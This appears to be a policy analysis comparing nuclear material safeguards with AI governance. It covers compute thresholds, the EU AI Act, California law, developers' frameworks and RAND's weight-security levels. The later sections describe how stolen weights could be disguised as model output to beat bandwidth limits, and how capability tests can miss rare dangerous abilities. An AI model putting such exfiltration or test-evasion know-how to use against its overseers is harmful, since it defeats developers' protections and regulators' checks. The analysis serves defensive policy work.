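Baker's figures for chips assume a violation that takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a whole year. On H100s, that would be at least 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times MIRI's limit. To be cautious, he also assumed that the world had 2.5 billion AI chips, over a hundred times Epoch's count. These two differences nearly cancel. With MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch's 20.2 million chips (all treated as H100s) and Baker's 90 percent chance of detection, his formula gives about 590,000 examinations a year. That is just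 above the top of his range and between three and four times the number of items he estimated for the IAEA.

Staff could be the larger expense. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing after an April 2026 research event, compare salaries but do not give a full estimate. Inspectors at the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspectorate that paid $500,000 would spend roughly four to six times as much per inspector as the IAEA does. It would also need people at large data centers year-round, and Baker's count of inspections does not include this permanent presence.

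MIRI's draft would divide the regular budget among the members of its governing council, which at first would be only the United States and China. This would avoid the IAEA's difficulty in persuading more than a hundred governments to pay for stricter checks, but it would also make the system dependent on two rivals.

### A limit that goes out of date

The SQ has stayed the same since 1977, but AI training becomes more efficient every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. This is an average of uneven past progress. Ho and colleagues also found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

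A small difference in the yearly rate makes a very large difference after a few years. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The middle row uses the 2024 estimate, and the other rows illustrate slower and faster progress.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after 5 years | Time on 16 H100s after 5 years | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.1 × 10²² | 57 days | 6.6 |
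| Threefold | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 days | 4.2 |
| Fivefold | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 14 hours | 2.9 |

At the middle rate, a little over four years from now a developer could train today's banned model without approval, unless the limits were lowered. The hardware threshold would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, but do not think governments should monitor them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small sites leave few traces.

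Belfield describes a threshold that was meant to rise instead. Several governments had converged on 10²⁶ FLOP as the point for extra scrutiny, and this was to be raised over time so that it affected only a few of the largest models. A rising threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch whoever is furthest ahead. MIRI wants to keep every model below a certain level of capability, so its threshold has to fall. The SQ is more like MIRI's threshold, because 8 kg of plutonium is just as dangerous when another country acquires 80 kg.

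The same distinction applies to old chips. Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips because newer ones soon outperform them. A company trying to stay ahead would need new chips, but as training methods improve, a working old chip becomes more useful to someone trying to reach a fixed level of capability.

The proposers reply that somebody must have the power to revise the limits. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would propose changes as methods improved. If delay would endanger security, its director-general could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of clusters that owners must declare and the boundaries of banned research. An emergency change would expire after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and each council member would have a veto.

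This would probably work well after a sudden discovery like the transformer, if both governments were alarmed. It might work less well for gradual progress. At a threefold yearly improvement, the computation needed falls by about 9 percent a month, so no single month would look like an emergency, but each reduction in the threshold would bring more companies under inspection. The IAEA's experience with its supposedly provisional SQ is a discouraging precedent.

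Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored runs, which the technical body would use to track whether efficiency was still improving. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop better methods from undermining the limits on chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Even an imperfect ban could provide more time. If it slowed the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed to train today's banned model would stay above 10²² FLOP for about 11 years instead of four. Checking what researchers are thinking about would be much harder than checking a serial number, though,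 and the IAEA's accounting offers little guidance on how to do it.

Some improvements would not count toward a training threshold. Developers can make a finished model perform better by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training total. A finished model might also help to design its successors. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. Somebody would have to reassess this for every new generation. If a model could do so, inspectors would have to monitor how people used it as well as how developers trained it, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

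## Could duties on AI developers rise in tiers as nuclear security duties do?

Laws in the European Union and some American states already add duties once training an AI model takes more than a set amount of computation. Some developers promise extra safeguards when tests suggest that a model has become dangerous, and security specialists have drawn up a scale for protecting model weights from theft. Each system resembles Categories I to III in part, but none gives a regulator a table that matches a measured hazard to a fixed set of protections. None can rely on stock checks to detect theft, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

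### Laws that start from computation

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its model's training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain robust cybersecurity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

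The Act presumes that a model belongs in the higher tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that remains in the text as amended on 27 July 2026 (European Commission's *Article 51*). The provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will (European Commission's *Article 52*). If the two weeks started only at the threshold, the training could be over before the Commission heard about it, because 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days under the assumptions used earlier. Providers can give earlier notice because they plan large runs and allocate the computing power in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*).

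A provider can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do, but the provider has the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must bring new evidence.

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. An annex to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, which include test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 business users in the EU have registered for it. The nuclear table, by contrast, puts 2 kg of plutonium in Category I regardless of how many customers the operator has.

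Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and that the Commission can follow up with its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

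California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. A company that trains such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased weights. It must also send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally.

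New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures for computation and revenue but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The table applies the EU and California triggers to four imaginary developers. The first has a model about the size of GPT-4.

| Training computation and yearly revenue | EU AI Act | California |
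|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $2 billion | Higher tier | Not covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $100 million | Higher tier | Transparency report and incident reports |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $2 billion | Higher tier | All duties |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, any revenue, unusually dangerous model | Higher tier only if the Commission designates it | Not covered |

A revenue test reasonably spares small companies the cost of writing frameworks and reports. But it would be a poor way to decide how well a company must guard its model weights, because a model stolen from a small company may be as dangerous as one stolen from a large one. Under the nuclear rules, a laboratory with 2 kg of plutonium needs Category I protection regardless of its finances.

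Nuclear duties also begin when an operator has the material, whereas many duties on AI developers begin when they put a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the EU law may cover models they never release publicly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the example of a model used for internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others. It is less clear that the law would cover a model used only for the developer's own research, even though such a model might be the most attractive to a thief.

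### Levels that developers set for themselves

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. High models require safeguards before release, while Critical models also require them during development, which makes the Critical level more like nuclear protection.

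OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI placed the model at Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

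Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, though how much help crosses the threshold is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

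Developers can also change the rules. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's reasoning has some force because a pause by one company might only let a less careful one get ahead. But nuclear regulators set minimum levels of protection partly so that operators cannot compete by cutting security.

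California's law limits this freedom a little. A large developer must follow its published framework and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The state does not set the thresholds, so a developer can still raise one if it publishes its reasons.

Another weakness of the older version of Anthropic's policy was that its security targets were hard to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it only 10 percent on this point, although the policy listed the thieves its security should stop, including criminal groups, terrorists, employees and state programs that use untargeted methods. An inspector can count the barriers around a plutonium store, but would find it hard to verify a promise to be highly protected against most attackers.

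### A scale for protecting weights

The best-known attempt to make such promises concrete is a report by RAND (2024), an American research organization. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. They proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each with a sample set of measures. The levels are cumulative, like the nuclear categories.

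| Level | Attackers a developer can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Software that limits copying, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
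| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The number of layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again from SL4 to SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, and the layers were independent, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25 percent at SL3, 6 percent at SL4 and 0.4 percent at SL5. But real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator with access to several of them. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

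The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed over whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

RAND's scale describes levels of security but does not specify which level a particular model needs. It is like a list of the guards and barriers required for each category of nuclear material, without the table that assigns material to categories. The AI laws and company frameworks do sort models, but they give few details about how to guard them.

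AI developers could not reach SL5 in 2024, and most seem to have been well below it since. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that the companies do not publish this information, so the estimate is only one person's guess.

A cross-industry task force has begun to write a standard for the top level. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is dated March and was released in May. The draft describes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes defending against such an attack with a network that has no outside connections. Within the network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights of the most sensitive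 models and run only code that the developer had tested and signed.

Many of the draft's physical measures resemble those at a Category I store. Two authorized people must always be present, visitors need an escort, and everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors. The draft also sorts staff into five levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each successive level.

The draft differs most from nuclear practice in leaving decisions to the developer. The developer designates the "covered models" that need SL5, and its chief security officer approves the facilities. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can be good enough and think governments may have to help. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so for now it is a plan, and no regulator could impose it as a tier.

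### The four systems side by side

| | Nuclear Categories I to III | AI laws | Developers' frameworks | Security levels for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the tier | Element, enrichment, mass and radiation | Training computation, plus capability or reach in the EU and revenue in California and New York | What the model can do in tests | The attackers the developer needs to stop |
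| Who measures it | The operator, overseen by a national regulator | The developer, though the European Commission can run its own evaluations | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The developer |
| What higher tiers add | Extra secure areas, vetted staff and closer links to response forces | In the EU, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity; in California, a published framework and reports on internal use | At OpenAI, safeguards before release (High) and during development (Critical) | Fewer connections, stricter vetting and more independent layers |
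| Adversary assumed | Thieves and saboteurs whom each state describes in its own threat assessment | No particular adversary | People who would misuse the model, thieves and, in some cases, the model itself | From amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5 |
| How a holder moves down | Removes material, spreads it out or, under some American rules, dilutes it | In the EU, shows that the model lacks the capabilities; in California, has revenue of $500 million or less | Reassesses the model or rewrites the framework | Decides that the model no longer needs the protection |

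The last row shows that outsiders can check much less in AI than in nuclear security. A regulator can confirm that a plant has shipped away 500 g of plutonium. When a developer lowers its assessment of a model, outsiders need the test results, and probably access to the model, to know whether the change is justified.

The bottom row also does not show that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whatever later tests find. Once the weights are public, guarding particular copies is pointless, as RAND notes. The developer no longer has any security burden for that model, but the hazard may be greater than before.

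### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Material accounting can detect theft because stolen material is missing from the store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so even careful accounting would miss a complete theft. In the terms used for a plutonium plant, the material unaccounted for would be zero. Seals would also fail to reveal theft by someone authorized to open the file.

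A developer therefore has to catch the copy as it leaves. This is easier with frontier models because their weights can take up terabytes. The table shows how long it would take to transfer one terabyte over connections of different speeds.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
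| 1 megabit a second | 3 months |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |

A hard limit on the speed of outgoing data protects a model's weights roughly as a thick wall protects plutonium, by giving guards time to respond. It works well for a model that only the developer's researchers use, but a model with many customers has to send out a lot of data. If 100,000 people each received ten words a second, the answers would take up about 48 megabits a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers could then take a terabyte through the same connection in two days.

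*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's output to make this kind of disguise harder. The check is meant to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which would help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered speed limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

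Copying also makes the quantity held a poor guide to the hazard. Someone who steals 4 kg of plutonium has more than someone who steals 2 kg, but someone who steals one copy of a model can make a thousand. The thief is then limited by the computing power available to run them. A formula quantity that added up the copies of a model's weights at a site would therefore not be a useful measure.

Extra copies do raise the risk of theft, because each is another place to steal from. Suppose each site with a copy has an independent 5 percent chance of having it stolen in a year. The developer's chance of losing the model is then 14 percent with three sites and 40 percent with ten. Thieves who want enough plutonium from Category II stores must succeed several times, whereas a single theft is enough to take a whole model. A rule like Canada's, which treats stores more than 1,000 meters apart as separate,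 would therefore be a mistake for model weights. Every full copy needs the protection of the highest tier the model belongs to, and a developer should keep as few copies as it can.

Restrictions on use, such as those OpenAI put on the public version of Astra, are a reason to allow wider access to a service but not to guard the weights less. They resemble dilution, but someone who steals diluted plutonium still has to extract it, while someone who steals weights gets the model without the monitoring and access limits that protect the public version.

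A thief might also want know-how for making AI systems better, which is not in the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five levels to this know-how. An insight may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limiting how fast data can move over a cable would not prevent its theft. The paper recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This would slow research, since scientists usually work better when they can talk freely to each other.

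### What each measurement misses

The amount of computation used in training is a good first measurement because a developer can estimate it beforehand and a regulator can compare it with one published number. But like the mass of nuclear material, it is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

The kind of model matters too. The EU's criteria for designation include the types of data a model takes in and produces, such as biological sequences. A model trained on such data with well under 10²⁵ FLOP might be dangerous in one narrow field. Modifications are another gap, because the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only in exceptional cases. A small amount of extra training could remove a model's safeguards while adding almost nothing to its total training compute.

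Capability tests measure the hazard more directly, much as the Energy Department's attractiveness levels do for nuclear material. But their results are less repeatable than a chemist's measurement of the plutonium in a solution, which should be nearly the same from one day to the next. An AI test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. If the model fails, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

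Even skilled testers can miss a dangerous capability by chance. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts, testers who try 100 times have a 37 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. They would need about 300 attempts to bring that down to 5 percent, and an attacker could try thousands of times. The EU law's preamble states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it has gone on the market (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*).

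### Computation first, tests later

The two measurements have different weaknesses, so there is a good case for using one after the other. A regulator could require notice and strong protection for every model above a computation threshold, then adjust the duties when tests show what the model can do. RAND similarly suggests that developers might apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed.

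For a single model, the sequence might go like this:

1. The developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and notifies the regulator before it starts.
2. It guards the weights from the first day of training at the level set for untested models.
3. Testers who do not depend on the developer evaluate the model before release and again after major changes.
4. If the results are worrying, the duties increase. If they are reassuring, the developer may ask for lighter ones, but it has to supply the evidence.

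EU law already includes much of the first and last steps, including the burden of proof on the provider. It is weakest on the second step, because it requires cybersecurity but has no equivalent of the fences and guards listed for each nuclear category.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that detailed rules for advanced AI would soon go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes, which is a reason to leave those details open at first. They recommend that regulators begin mostly with broad principles, closely supervise how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection also became more specific as the agency revised them.

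Their argument depends on close supervision, which may be hard to provide. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that regulators have limited expertise and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. If a regulator cannot run its own tests, it can only review the developer's paperwork in the third step, and principles give the developer more leeway than a table would.

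A second objection is that the threshold will miss some dangerous models. The European Commission can designate smaller models, which partly answers the objection, but it first has to learn that such a model exists, and nobody has to notify it of a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also more harmless ones. The Commission can change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve, but had not done so by July 2026.

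Developers could object that the default protections would be too expensive for models that turn out to be harmless. This objection is not very persuasive at SL2 or SL3, because a company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has commercial reasons to protect the model anyway. It is much stronger at SL4 and SL5, where the measures interfere with research. A regulator would do better to require something like SL3 for untested models and keep the higher levels for models that tests have shown to be dangerous or that are strongly suspected of being so.

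Timing would still be a problem. A plant manager knows which category of material a store will hold before building it. An AI developer may not learn that it needs SL5 until it tests a finished model, and by then it is too late to order new chips or build a shielded facility. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to prepare years ahead so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Astra went from a possible Critical rating to a confirmed one in less than four weeks. Even a well-prepared developer would have had to stop work on such a model for months or continue with weaker protection than its own assessment required.
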